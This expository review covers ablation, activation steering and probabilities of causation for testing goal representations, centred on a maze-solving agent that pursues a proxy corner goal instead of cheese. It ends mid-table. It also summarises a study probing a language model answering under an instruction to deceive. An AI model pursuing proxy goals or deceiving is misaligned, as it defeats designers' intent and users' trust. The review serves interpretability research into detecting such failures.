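# Necessity and sufficiency tests for goal representations: ablation, activation steering and the question of dormancy

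## The maze agent, its goals and the two kinds of test

Ablation and activation steering are two ways of finding out whether a neural network uses the information it holds. A neural network turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a move, by computing many thousands of intermediate numbers called activations. Some activations may carry information about a goal, such as the location of a goal object, and these form a goal representation. In ablation, researchers delete or overwrite the representation and check whether behaviour changes. In activation steering, they add to it or set it to a new value and check whether behaviour changes to match.

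Researchers need necessity and sufficiency tests because a network can represent a goal without acting on it. A convenient case is a small network that moves a mouse through mazes containing a piece of cheese. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained the network in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), and Mini, Grietzer and colleagues later examined its internals and edited its activations in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023).

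### The network and its training

The mazes come from Procgen, a suite of arcade-like games with randomly generated levels. Each maze sits on a 25×25 grid, with extra wall around the smaller ones. The mazes have no loops, so there is exactly one shortest path between any two squares. The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner. At every time step, the network receives the whole maze as a 64×64 colour image and returns a probability for each of five actions: up, down, left, right and staying put. It has no memory of earlier steps.

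Langosco and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts a network's parameters to make actions that lead to reward more probable. The only reward was 10 for reaching the cheese, which ended the episode. Training ran for 200 million time steps on 100,000 mazes, all with the cheese somewhere in the 5×5 block of squares at the top right. After training, the experimenters put the cheese anywhere in the maze. They trained 15 such networks, each with an n×n cheese region, for n from 1 to 15. Mini and colleagues worked mainly on this network, with n = 5.

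The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides small filters across a grid, so each number it produces depends on a small patch of that grid. Its output is a stack of grids called channels. The 15 layers form three blocks of five, and each block halves the resolution of the grids. Mini and colleagues made their edits just after the eighth layer, where the network has 128 channels of 16×16 activations, or 32,768 numbers. These grids preserve the layout of the maze, with each activation corresponding to a patch about one and a half maze squares wide, so a researcher can find the activations for a given place in the maze.

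### Goal misgeneralisation

When the cheese can be anywhere in the maze, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes passes the turning and continues towards the top-right corner. It doesn't bump into walls or wander. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent outside its training conditions keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal. They contrast it with a capability failure, in which the agent does nothing sensible. The intended objective is the reward the designers had in mind, here the cheese. The agent instead pursues a proxy goal, something that coincided with reward during training, which here is the corner.

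Their formal definition compares two explanations of a path τ through the environment. On one, the path comes from something that seeks reward under some reward function R. On the other, it comes from a "device", a fixed rule d that maps observations to actions:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Here η is the weight that each reward function or rule has before the path is observed. An agent misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment while, on average, its paths are more probable under the first formula than under the second. The measure worked as intended in a simple grid world. Scripted paths towards the goal's old position had a negative log-probability of 14.1 under the goal-seeking formula and 30 under the device formula (lower is a better fit). For paths that moved at random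 after leaving a memorised route, the values were 72 and 69. The sums quickly become intractable in larger environments, and for the maze networks Langosco and colleagues relied on watching where the mouse went.

Goal misgeneralisation can happen here because, if the cheese is always near the corner, a mouse that seeks the corner earns almost as much reward as one that seeks cheese. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training for the highest average reward is open to goal misgeneralisation when situations that separate the proxy from the true goal are rare enough. How rare depends on the task. In CoinRun, a platform game whose coin normally lies at the right-hand end of the level, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*,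 repeated the experiment and found that spreading coins over the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to seek them anywhere. In the mazes, by contrast, performance improved as the cheese region grew, but the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

The n = 5 network is useful because it often, but not always, pursues cheese outside the top-right 5×5 squares, whereas the networks with n = 1 and n = 2 never did.

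More recent work suggests that such mixtures are ordinary. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to seek objects of a given colour and shape, most of them on one object and then on another. They then offered each agent pairs of objects it had never seen together. A single score per object predicted which of the two an agent would reach more often in 89.73% of held-out pairs, so the preferences were fairly consistent even though training hadn't required this. A preference for the first object's features also persisted through the second stage of training, even when those features no longer earned reward. These findings make it plausible that a network carries a goal from earlier training, but because they concern only behaviour, they don't show how.

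### When the mouse goes for the cheese

In some mazes the cheese lies on the way to the top-right corner, so the mouse's goal can't be inferred from its route. Mini and colleagues therefore looked at mazes with a decision square, where the paths to the cheese and to the corner split. They ran the network once in each of 10,000 random mazes, then discarded those without a decision square and those with cheese in the top-right 5×5 squares. In the remaining 5,239 runs, always guessing that the mouse would go to the cheese would be right 71.4% of the time.

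They tried eleven measures of distance as predictors and kept three. The others either did worse than always guessing the same outcome or overlapped so heavily that their estimated effects changed sign from one random split of the data to the next. A logistic regression on the remaining three predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy.

| Distance | Coefficient | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
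| Cheese to top-right square, straight line | −1.405 | 75.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, steps along the path | −0.577 | 81.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | −0.516 | 81.7% |

All three coefficients are negative, so the mouse is less likely to go for the cheese as each distance increases. Most of the predictive power comes from the distance between the cheese and the corner. An optimal agent would generally ignore the straight-line distance from the decision square, because only steps delay the reward. Mini and colleagues take its effect as a sign that visual closeness to the cheese triggers the pursuit. The evidence for this is weak, because dropping the measure lowers accuracy by less than a percentage point, and among the 13 networks with n from 3 to 15, its coefficient was zero in three and positive in one. The other two coefficients were negative in every network.

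The regression does support the claim that the choice depends on the maze. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals, each active in some contexts. "Cheese" and "corner" are only approximate names for these goals. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the team's forum post on the same experiments, describes mazes in which the mouse settles well below the top-right region. The team admits there that it at first dismissed these cases as exceptions.

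### Reading, removing and adding

To find the mechanism behind a network's behaviour, researchers have to look at its activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), sets out the standard tools. The first is the probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict some property of the input from the activations. If it succeeds on new inputs, the property can be decoded at that point in the network. In *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024) trained probes on a related maze agent to distinguish 2,000 mazes with cheese at one fixed position from 2,000 without cheese. On the output of the first convolutional layer, the probe scored 99.88% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cheese and false alarms.

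A probe leaves the network as it was. Ablation changes it. One common form takes the activations h, finds the direction w along which a probe reads the property, and subtracts whatever lies along it:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^{\top} w}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

Other forms of ablation set activations to zero or replace them with values from a different input. In the maze, an experimenter can overwrite the channels that track the cheese's location (Mini and colleagues found eleven) with values from a maze where the cheese is elsewhere. If the mouse still turns towards the real cheese, its choice did not depend on those channels alone.

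Activation steering works the other way round. The experimenter picks a direction v, often the difference between average activations in two conditions, and adds a multiple of it while the network processes an input:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

The number α sets the strength of the steering, and a negative α subtracts the steering vector. A cruder version sets chosen activations to a fixed value. In the maze, that can mean raising a single activation at a spot without cheese to see whether the mouse heads there.

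### Why a decodable goal may go unused

The result from Oozeer and colleagues shows that being able to decode information from a network's activations is weak evidence that the network uses it. The cheese is visible in the input image, so a classifier can find it in the activations before the network has computed a route. Finding it in later layers doesn't show much either, because the network has shortcuts that add a layer's input back to its output, and these can carry information forward whether or not later layers use it. The probe scores are consistent with this. They stayed at 99.88% or above at the outputs of the residual blocks, which include the shortcuts, through all three stages of the network, but ranged from 0% to 69% on the convolutions inside those blocks.

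A sufficiently flexible probe can also succeed by computing a property that the network never computed, or by picking up on noise. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend simple probes and a control in which the probe is trained on random labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its success on the real labels means little. Even a well-controlled probe shows only that the information is present.

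Experiments that combine probes with interventions have repeatedly found a gap between what a probe can decode and what the network uses. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviewed work on language models in which researchers removed properties such as parts of speech, and noted that high probe accuracy did not necessarily go with a large loss of performance after removal. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, give an especially clear example, using a network that processes an image as patches and counts the black shapes in it. In the final layers, a probe could read the total count from a patch containing a shape with over 90% accuracy, yet swapping in that patch's activations from an image with a different count did not change the network's answer. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly on the same patches, but the swap changed the answer. They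 tested a single trained network on 20 pairs of images, which is enough to show that decodability can mislead in both directions, but not how often it does.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, looked for the same gap in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model, when it answered "True" or "False" under an instruction to deceive. They broke its activations into thousands of features and ranked them first by how closely they matched a truth probe and then by how sensitive the answer was to them. The top features in the two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Deleting shared features flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked highly only for matching the probe and 1% for random features. Part of that difference follows from the design, since the shared features were selected partly because the answer was sensitive to them. The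 difference also narrowed, to 12.2% against 8.5%, when the researchers ranked the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other. Even so, the features the probe relied on were a poor guide to those the model relied on.

The same doubt applies to the mouse. Suppose it reaches a decision square, passes the turning to the cheese and heads for the corner. The proxy goal is driving its behaviour, but a probe would very probably still find the cheese's location in the activations. That representation could be in use, pulling the mouse towards the cheese but outweighed by a stronger pull from the corner. It could be dormant, with no influence in this maze but able to drive the mouse to the cheese if activated. Or it could be inert, readable by a probe but with no effect on behaviour even when activated. The mouse takes the same route in all three cases, so neither watching it nor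 using a probe can show which is true. The answer may also differ between mazes. This network reaches the cheese in most of the mazes where it has to choose, so some representation of the cheese must be in use in many of them.

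## What it means for behaviour to need a representation, or for a representation to suffice

To find out whether the cheese representation is in use, dormant or inert, an experimenter has to change it and watch what the mouse does. A representation is necessary for a behaviour, in a stated context, if the behaviour would not have occurred there without it. It is sufficient, in a stated context, if putting it in place brings the behaviour about. Both definitions are counterfactual, meaning they concern what would have happened if one thing had been different. Records of how often the representation and the behaviour occur together can't establish necessity or sufficiency.

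### Probabilities of causation

In *Probabilities of causation* (1999), the computer scientist Judea Pearl defined necessity and sufficiency as probabilities. He wanted to give a formal meaning to the legal standard that a defendant's act was "more probable than not" the cause of some damage. Tian and Pearl's sequel, *Probabilities of Causation* (2013), worked out how precisely data can determine these probabilities. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) still treats the definitions as standard.

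Let X be whether a goal signal in the network is on, and Y whether the mouse reaches the cheese. Lower-case x and y mean that these are true, and x′ and y′ that they are false. A subscript marks an intervention, so $y_x$ means "the mouse would reach the cheese if the signal were on", and $y'_{x'}$ means "the mouse would not reach the cheese if the signal were off". To work out such a term, one deletes whatever normally determines X, sets X by hand and lets the rest of the system run. Overwriting an activation in a network does just this. The three probabilities are:

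$$\text{PN}=P(y'_{x'}\mid x,y),\qquad \text{PS}=P(y_x\mid x',y'),\qquad \text{PNS}=P(y_x,\,y'_{x'})$$

Among mazes where the signal was on and the mouse reached the cheese, the probability of necessity (PN) is the share in which the mouse would have missed the cheese with the signal off. Epidemiologists use the same quantity to judge whether an exposure caused a patient's illness. Among mazes where the signal was off and the mouse missed the cheese, the probability of sufficiency (PS) is the share in which the mouse would have reached it with the signal on. A health official might similarly want to know what share of healthy, unexposed people would fall ill if exposed to a hazard. The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the share of all mazes in which the mouse would reach the cheese with the signal on but not with it off.

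A simple identity links them:

$$\text{PNS}=P(x,y)\,\text{PN}+P(x',y')\,\text{PS}$$

To see why, take a maze in which the outcome depends on the signal. If the signal is on, the mouse reaches the cheese, and the maze is among those that PN covers. If the signal is off, the mouse misses the cheese, and the maze is among those that PS covers. Adding the probabilities of these two cases gives PNS. The identity also shows that one value of PNS is compatible with many pairs of PN and PS.

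### Four toy circuits

Suppose a network has a goal signal and a second signal, each either on or off. Both are on in 30 of 100 mazes, only the goal signal in 30, only the second in 20, and neither in 20. The experimenter removes the goal signal in the mazes where it was on and the mouse reached the cheese, and adds it in the mazes where it was off and the mouse did not. The results depend on how the network combines the signals.

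| Circuit | The mouse reaches the cheese if | Removal stops it in | Addition makes it happen in | PN | PS | PNS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal signal alone | the goal signal is on | 60 of 60 mazes | 40 of 40 mazes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Goal signal OR backup | either signal is on | 30 of 60 | 20 of 20 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Goal signal AND gate | both signals are on | 30 of 30 | 20 of 40 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
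| Disconnected goal signal | the second signal is on | 0 of 30 | 0 of 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a backup, removing one signal doesn't change where the mouse goes in the 30 mazes where both signals are on, because the second signal is enough to take it to the cheese. Philosophers call this overdetermination. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates it with two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so a test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause.

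With a gate, adding the goal signal fails in the 20 mazes where neither signal was on, because the goal signal can't affect behaviour by itself. Removing it always works, since the mouse only reached the cheese when both signals were on. When the signal is disconnected, neither test changes the mouse's behaviour, although a probe could read the signal perfectly.

The identity holds in every row. For the backup circuit, the goal signal is on and the mouse reaches the cheese in 60% of mazes, while the signal is off and the mouse doesn't reach the cheese in 20%. PNS is therefore 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.5.

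### How a backup can look like a switched-off signal

In the backup circuit, removing the goal signal stopped the mouse in half the mazes because the backup was often off. Real backups may respond to the same thing as the signal they back up. Suppose both signals are on in 60 mazes and off in the other 40. Removing the goal signal then stops the mouse in none of the 60, and adding it works in all of the other 40.

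Another network might have its goal signal off in all 100 mazes. The cheese's location can still be read from its activations, but the signal is too weak to affect the mouse. The mouse still reaches the cheese in 60 mazes, because the cheese lies on the way to the top-right corner, and goes past it in the other 40. Erasing the faint signal changes nothing in the 60 mazes, and raising it to full strength takes the mouse to the cheese in all of the other 40, so the score is again 0 of 60 and 40 of 40.

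Removing a signal can have no effect while adding it works, whether the signal is redundant and was active on every successful run, or dormant and was active on none. PS is 1 and PNS is 0.4 in both networks, but PN differs, and recording both removals as "no effect" hides this. PN is 0 for the redundant signal and undefined for the dormant one, because there is no maze in which the dormant signal was on and the mouse reached the cheese.

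The two networks may have the same wiring, since in each the mouse reaches the cheese if the goal signal or something else takes it there. They differ in whether the goal signal was active. The experimenter can test this by removing the other cause and leaving the goal signal alone. The mouse will still reach the cheese if the goal signal was active, but not if it was dormant. This test requires knowing what the other cause is and where to find it.

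A gate can mislead in the opposite way. If it is shut in every maze tested, the mouse never reaches the cheese, and neither removing nor adding the goal signal changes that. The signal looks disconnected, even though it would drive the mouse if the gate were open.

### Why the context belongs in the claim

The results changed without any change to the goal signal's own connections. In the backup circuit, PN is 1 − b, where b is how often the backup is on in mazes where the goal signal is on. PN was 0.5 in the first set of mazes and 0 once the two signals came on together. In the gate circuit, PS is the share of mazes without the goal signal in which the gate is open. The claim that the mouse needs the cheese signal is therefore incomplete without the set of mazes it applies to.

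A fire needs both a lit match and oxygen, so PN is 1 for each. Oxygen is nearly always present and lit matches are rare, so striking a match will usually start a fire, while adding oxygen where there was none will usually do nothing. PS is therefore high for the match and low for the oxygen, even though they play the same role in the rule that produces the fire. In a world with little oxygen and many lit matches, the PS values would be reversed.

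Neuroscientists have met the same problem in memory research. Several studies found that animals could retrieve memories without the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus, yet activating it could be enough to trigger retrieval. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* concludes that retrieval without a region shows only that the region is dispensable under a defined set of conditions.

### What an average effect leaves out

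Experiments often report a single number, the average effect of switching the signal on rather than off:

$$\text{average effect}=P(y_x)-P(y_{x'})$$

An average effect tells us less than a claim about necessity or sufficiency. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) explains that it averages over all individuals, whereas the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) measures how often the cause makes the difference. In a single case, the effect can be +1 (the signal brings the behaviour about), 0 (it makes no difference) or −1 (it prevents the behaviour). *Personalized Decision Making* (2022) uses the same breakdown for patients who benefit from a treatment, are unaffected by it or are harmed by it. If the signal brings the mouse to the cheese in half the mazes and keeps it away in the other half, the average effect is zero, even though the signal determines the outcome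 in every maze.

Averages other than zero are ambiguous too. Suppose that the mouse reaches the cheese in 70 of 100 mazes with the signal forced on and in 30 with it forced off, which makes the average effect 0.4. Perhaps the signal makes the difference in 40 mazes and none in the rest. Or perhaps it takes the mouse to the cheese in 70 mazes and keeps it away in the other 30. PNS is 0.4 in the first case and 0.7 in the second. These are the two extremes that Tian and Pearl derive:

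$$\max\bigl[0,\;P(y_x)-P(y_{x'})\bigr]\;\le\;\text{PNS}\;\le\;\min\bigl[P(y_x),\;P(y'_{x'})\bigr]$$

They also prove that average effects alone place no limits on PN or PS. PNS equals the average effect if switching the signal on never prevents the behaviour, a condition called monotonicity. All four toy circuits satisfy monotonicity. Even so, the backup and gate circuits both have an average effect of 0.5, although the signal is always sufficient but often unnecessary in the backup circuit, and always necessary but often insufficient in the gate circuit.

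Doctors have to rely on a drug's average effect across patients, because they can't see how the same patient would have fared both with and without it. Researchers who study networks can run the same maze twice, once with the edit and once without, and count the mazes in which the outcome changes. Averaging over mazes discards this information.

### Restoring and corrupting activations

Researchers often run both tests by activation patching, which overwrites some of the activations in one run with activations recorded in another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) starts from a "clean" input that produces the behaviour and a similar "corrupted" input that does not. For the mouse, these could be a maze in which it goes to the cheese and the same maze without cheese.

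Noising copies corrupted activations into the clean run. If the behaviour breaks, the overwritten activations were necessary to maintain it. Denoising copies clean activations into the corrupted run. If this restores the behaviour, the copied activations were sufficient to restore it. Noising starts with signal and behaviour both present, as in PN, and denoising starts with both absent, as in PS. For experiments without matched inputs, Mueller recommends the same pairing, ablating a component when it is active and injecting high activations when it is not.

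Heimersheim and Nanda stress that noising and denoising are not symmetric. When a later component needs both of two inputs, noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one restores nothing because the other is still corrupted. When either input is enough, denoising one restores the behaviour, but noising only one does not break it because the other is still intact.

Their other example is an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early component copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". Noising identifies the words, the copying component and the neuron as necessary. Denoising one component at a time identifies only the neuron as sufficient, because its clean activation already contains the result of everything before it. Components close to the output can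 therefore pass a sufficiency test easily. Restoring the final layer of the maze network, for example, would restore any behaviour without providing evidence about goals.

The choice of inputs also determines what a patch can find. If the only difference between two mazes is the cheese, swapping activations between the runs identifies whatever depends on the cheese but misses the path-finding computation, which both runs share. Setting activations to zero is less selective because it removes all the information they carried. It can also push the network off-distribution, outside its normal range of activations. The documentation for *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score language models' answers, lists noising as a measure of necessity and denoising as a measure of sufficiency, and gives zero ablation a separate entry with a warning.

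Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, used the difference between noising and denoising to sort the connections inside GPT-2 small, an early language model. The model's task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They classed connections that only noising found as parts of AND gates, and those that only denoising found as parts of OR gates. They classed connections that both methods found as parts of what they call ADDER gates, in which every input contributes its own share.

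They then removed either one or two connections into the same component and measured how far the model's output shifted. At AND gates, removing two shifted the output about as much as removing one, while at ADDER gates removing two shifted it much more. At OR gates, removing one had little effect, but this follows partly from the definition of OR connections as the ones that noising misses. The sorting also works only if the two searches return similar numbers of connections, because otherwise some ADDER connections are misclassified. Still, the OR connections came almost entirely from components with the same function, as one would expect of backups.

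### A sufficient handle is not a necessary mechanism

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that researchers often read too much into a successful patch. They rely on Pearl's ladder of causation, which separates questions of association (does A go with B?), of intervention (does changing A change B?) and of counterfactuals (for this input, would changing A have changed B?). Evidence on one rung does not support a claim on a higher one. A typical patching experiment overwrites a set of components S and finds that the output changes on average:

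$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\bigl[p(y\mid \text{do}(h_S:=\tilde h_S),\,x)\bigr]\;\neq\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\bigl[p(y\mid x)\bigr]$$

Here x is an input (not the event "signal on", as above), y is the output, $h_S$ stands for the activations of S, and $\tilde h_S$ for the values that replace them. "Do" indicates that the experimenter set them, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is an average over inputs. Researchers then describe S as *the* mechanism behind the behaviour. That adds a claim of necessity, which for a particular input $x_0$ would be

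$$y_{h_S\leftarrow 0}(x_0)\;\neq\;y(x_0)$$

or in words, that the network would have given a different output on this input without S. It also adds a claim of uniqueness, that no other components could have done the job. The experiment supports neither. It gives researchers a sufficient handle, a place where they can push on the behaviour, but the network may normally produce the behaviour by other means. In the maze, making the mouse walk to an empty square by raising an activation would not show that its ordinary trips to the cheese depend on that activation.

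This argument is convincing for denoising and steering, and if anything it understates the problem. A shift in the average does not establish sufficiency in Pearl's sense either, because the patch might produce the behaviour on only one input in ten. The argument is less convincing for noising. If overwriting S in a maze stops the mouse from reaching the cheese, the experimenter has compared the two outcomes that the claim of necessity is about. Joshi and colleagues recommend running both noising and denoising as a practical step towards closing the gap.

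They nevertheless hold that counterfactual claims remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This is in tension with the earlier paper by Mueller, one of the co-authors, which describes counterfactuals as easy to obtain in networks because researchers control every activation. The two claims can both be right. Running a maze again with the cheese-tracking channels overwritten shows what that edit would have done in that maze. But it can't show whether the edit removed the cheese's location and nothing else, or which values amount to its absence.

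Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them. About half the claims could be read as stronger than the method allowed. Joshi and colleagues judged the strength of a claim from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", so the result measures loose wording and doesn't mean that half the findings are wrong.

### Are these the right words?

Some neuroscientists would stop using the terms "necessary" and "sufficient". Grace Lindsay, in The Transmitter's *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited for the study*, points out that in logic, a sufficient condition needs no help from anything else. By that standard, no brain structure is sufficient for a mouse's cries, since the mouse also needs lungs and vocal cords. A behaviour depends on many conditions that are sufficient only together. Researchers rarely know all of them, so a slightly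 different experiment can reverse the conclusion. Gomez-Marin, in *Causal circuit explanations of behavior*, objects that experimental manipulations only reproduce an effect in a given context, and that calling a circuit necessary and sufficient does not explain the behaviour.

Anderson and Sternberg (2019), in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*, reply that biologists use the words differently from logicians. In genetics they are shorthand for the results of two experiments. A gene is necessary for a process if disabling it prevents the process, and sufficient if boosting it causes the process in excess, or at a time or place where it does not normally occur. Calling a gene sufficient does not imply that it could produce the process by itself.

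This seems a good answer to the logical complaint, though it requires the context to be stated or understood. It doesn't answer Gomez-Marin, but perhaps it doesn't need to, because whether the mouse's behaviour depends on a representation is a narrower question than how the network produces the behaviour.

Anderson and Sternberg caution that when an experimenter manipulates a whole population of neurons, different members may be responsible for the effects of removal and addition. In the maze, the same could be true of the eleven cheese-tracking channels, so positive results from both tests would apply to the group and not to each channel. They also distinguish permissive causes, such as the petrol in a car, from instructive ones, such as the accelerator. The car stops without either, but only pressing the accelerator makes it go faster. Similarly, a channel that registers walls might be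 necessary for reaching the cheese without representing the cheese, and removal alone would not reveal this.

A harder objection is that most components of a network make a behaviour somewhat more or less likely, so a yes-or-no verdict on necessity or sufficiency depends on where the researcher draws the line. Suppose that at a decision square the log-odds of turning towards the cheese (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of turning to the probability of going on) are −2 with no goal signal, and that each of two signals adds 4.

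| Signals on | Log-odds | Probability of turning to the cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −2 | 11.9% |
| One | 2 | 88.1% |
| Both | 6 | 99.8% |

A signal contributes the same 4 units in both tests, but removing one when both are on lowers the probability by about 12 percentage points, while adding one when neither is on raises it by 76. If the researcher records only the more probable move, the addition changes the recorded move and the removal doesn't.

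Researchers can avoid this by reporting effect sizes instead of verdicts. They can state which inputs they used, what they replaced the activations with, how far the log-odds moved, and on how many inputs the behaviour changed. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer continuous measures that are roughly linear in the network's output scores (logits), because such measures capture partial contributions. "Necessary" and "sufficient" can then be shorthand for large effects in a stated context.

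Graded measures can still miss causes that back each other up. Mueller thinks that parallel causes in networks usually add up, so removing any one of them has a measurable effect. But if either of two signals alone can bring a component close to its maximum output, removing just one barely changes that output or the log-odds. The dependence then shows up only when the experimenter removes both signals.

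## Removal tests, and why removing a representation can change nothing

A removal test has to replace the activations it removes, because the next layer can't run without numerical input. The replacement can affect behaviour more than the removal does.

### Ways to remove a representation

Researchers can ablate activations by setting them to zero, replacing them with their average over many inputs, resampling them from another input, or projecting out a direction. Resampling from a matched input that lacks only the feature of interest is called counterfactual ablation, or noising.

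| Method | What it leaves behind | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | Nothing | Zero may be a value the network never meets |
| Averaging | Whatever is constant across the inputs | The average may resemble no real input |
| Resampling | Whatever the two inputs share | It inserts information about the other input |
| Counterfactual | Everything except the chosen difference | What remains may give the feature away |
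| Projection | Everything outside one direction | Copies of the feature may survive |

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of language models trained to reason, splits an activation into its mean over a set of reference inputs and its deviation from that mean on the current input:

$$a(x)=\mu+\delta(x)$$

Averaging removes only δ(x), while zeroing also removes μ. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) counts this in favour of averaging and resampling, because they delete what varies between inputs and leave general processing alone. Because averaging keeps μ, the choice of inputs also matters. If the cheese were on the same square in every maze used for the average, averaging would not remove its location.

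Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. Deletion removes information the network was using. Spoofing inserts false information, so that the network responds as it would to a different input, or in a way it never did in training. To separate the two, they searched for the constant value that does the least damage on average. Constants and resampled values all remove the information about the current input, so any damage beyond that minimum must come from spoofing.

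In a test on GPT-2 small, which had to complete sentences about Mary and John, each component's output was replaced with the constant that did the least damage. For the median component, this did only 11.1% as much damage as zeroing the output, 33.0% as much as replacing it with its average and 17.7% as much as resampling it. Most of the damage measured by the usual methods therefore came from the replacement values, so a large effect from zeroing is weak evidence that a network needs a component's information.

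### Projection can remove too little or too much

A network may store the same information along many directions, so removing one can leave the information readable. *Refit the Probe* (2026) deals with this by training a probe, projecting out the direction it uses, training a new probe on what remains, and repeating until no linear probe beats chance. In one model, the information needed for a task called Parity took 23 rounds to erase. A new probe then scored 0.514 (chance was 0.5), yet the model did the task as well as before. The model evidently didn't need what the probes had been reading at that layer. Removing only the first direction could not have shown this, because the model might have used the other 22.

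Even repeated projection only prevents linear probes from recovering a concept. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) notes that later layers may still recover an erased concept from other information, so it also trains a small neural network to test whether the concept is still detectable after the edit.

Projection can also damage a neighbouring feature. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) gives the geometry. Let u and v be directions of length 1 for two features, and let ρ be the cosine of the angle between them. Projecting out v shortens u to

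$$\|Pu\|^2=1-\rho^2$$

At ρ = 0.6, the second feature loses 36% of its squared length. The maze network was trained with the cheese always near the top-right corner, so its directions for cheese and corner may well overlap. If projecting out the cheese direction changed the mouse's route, a weaker corner signal might be part of the reason.

### Resampling the cheese-tracking channels

Mini and colleagues picked out the eleven cheese-tracking channels by eye. If these channels affect behaviour only through the cheese's location, overwriting them with values from another maze with the cheese on the same square should not change the mouse's behaviour. Values from a maze with the cheese on a different square should make the mouse act as if the cheese were on that square.

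The experiment used 200 mazes and measured how often the edit changed the most probable action at the decision square. The edit changed that action in 40% of mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The 11% reflects any other information in the channels, plus any damage from mixing the activations of two mazes. The gap of 29 percentage points is good evidence that the mouse's choice depends on the cheese location encoded in these channels.

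Resampling isn't a clean test of necessity, because it replaces the real location with a false one. In some mazes, the mouse may have changed course because the false location attracted it. The published examples suggest that both removing the real location and inserting a false one can affect the mouse's route. The mouse went to the false location when it was near the top right, but usually headed for the top-right corner when the false location was in the bottom right, which is closer to what plain removal should do.

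The 60% of mazes in which the most likely action stayed the same are harder to interpret. The false location may have been down the same branch as the real one, or the mouse may have been heading for the corner anyway. Other channels may also have carried the real location. The test would have missed a drop in that action's probability if the action was still the most likely one.

A second measurement gave weaker support. In 30 mazes, Mini and colleagues computed the action probabilities at every open square before and after the edit, and averaged the absolute changes. They repeated this with eleven other channels chosen at random.

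| Channels overwritten | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The changes are small partly because the average covers many squares where the cheese's location makes no difference. In a maze without loops, the moves toward two targets differ only on the path that joins them.

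The ratio between the two conditions is a bigger problem. For the cheese-tracking channels, the change with the cheese in the same place was still 70% as large as the change with the cheese in a different place. At decision squares it was 28% as large (11% against 40%). Channels that depended only on the cheese's location would have produced no change when the location stayed the same, so the strict form of the hypothesis fails on both measurements.

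The results are still consistent with a looser form of the hypothesis, in which the channels carry the cheese's location among other things. Moving the cheese increased the change by 0.38 percentage points for the cheese-tracking channels and did not increase it for the random ones. With only 30 mazes and no error estimates, this is modest evidence. Mini and colleagues call the result somewhat weaker than they would expect if the strict hypothesis were true. They also suspect that they picked channels with an unusually strong influence on actions in general, and note that the average can't distinguish many tiny shifts from a few large ones at pivotal squares.

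### Zeroing the direction channels

A follow-up study of the same network examined the last convolutional layer, just before the layers that produce the action probabilities. The experimenter made two mazes that differed by a single wall, so the path to the cheese led up in one and right in the other, and tested each in four orientations. The summed activation of channel 121 was above 35 in the two versions where the path led up, and at most 10.4 in the other six.

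Channel 121 tracked the mouse's move more closely than the cheese's location. A high value almost always meant that the cheese was up when the cheese was in its training region. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went up from about 95% of the decision squares where the value was high, but usually missed the cheese. Channel 73 tracked moves to the right in the same way. When its value was high and the cheese was outside the training region, the mouse went right 98% of the time, although the cheese was to the right only 33% of the time.

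The experimenter then zeroed channel 121 in 1,000 mazes of 15×15 squares with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, where going up seldom helps.

| | Unedited mouse found the cheese | Unedited mouse missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Edited mouse found the cheese | 36.6% | 15.7% |
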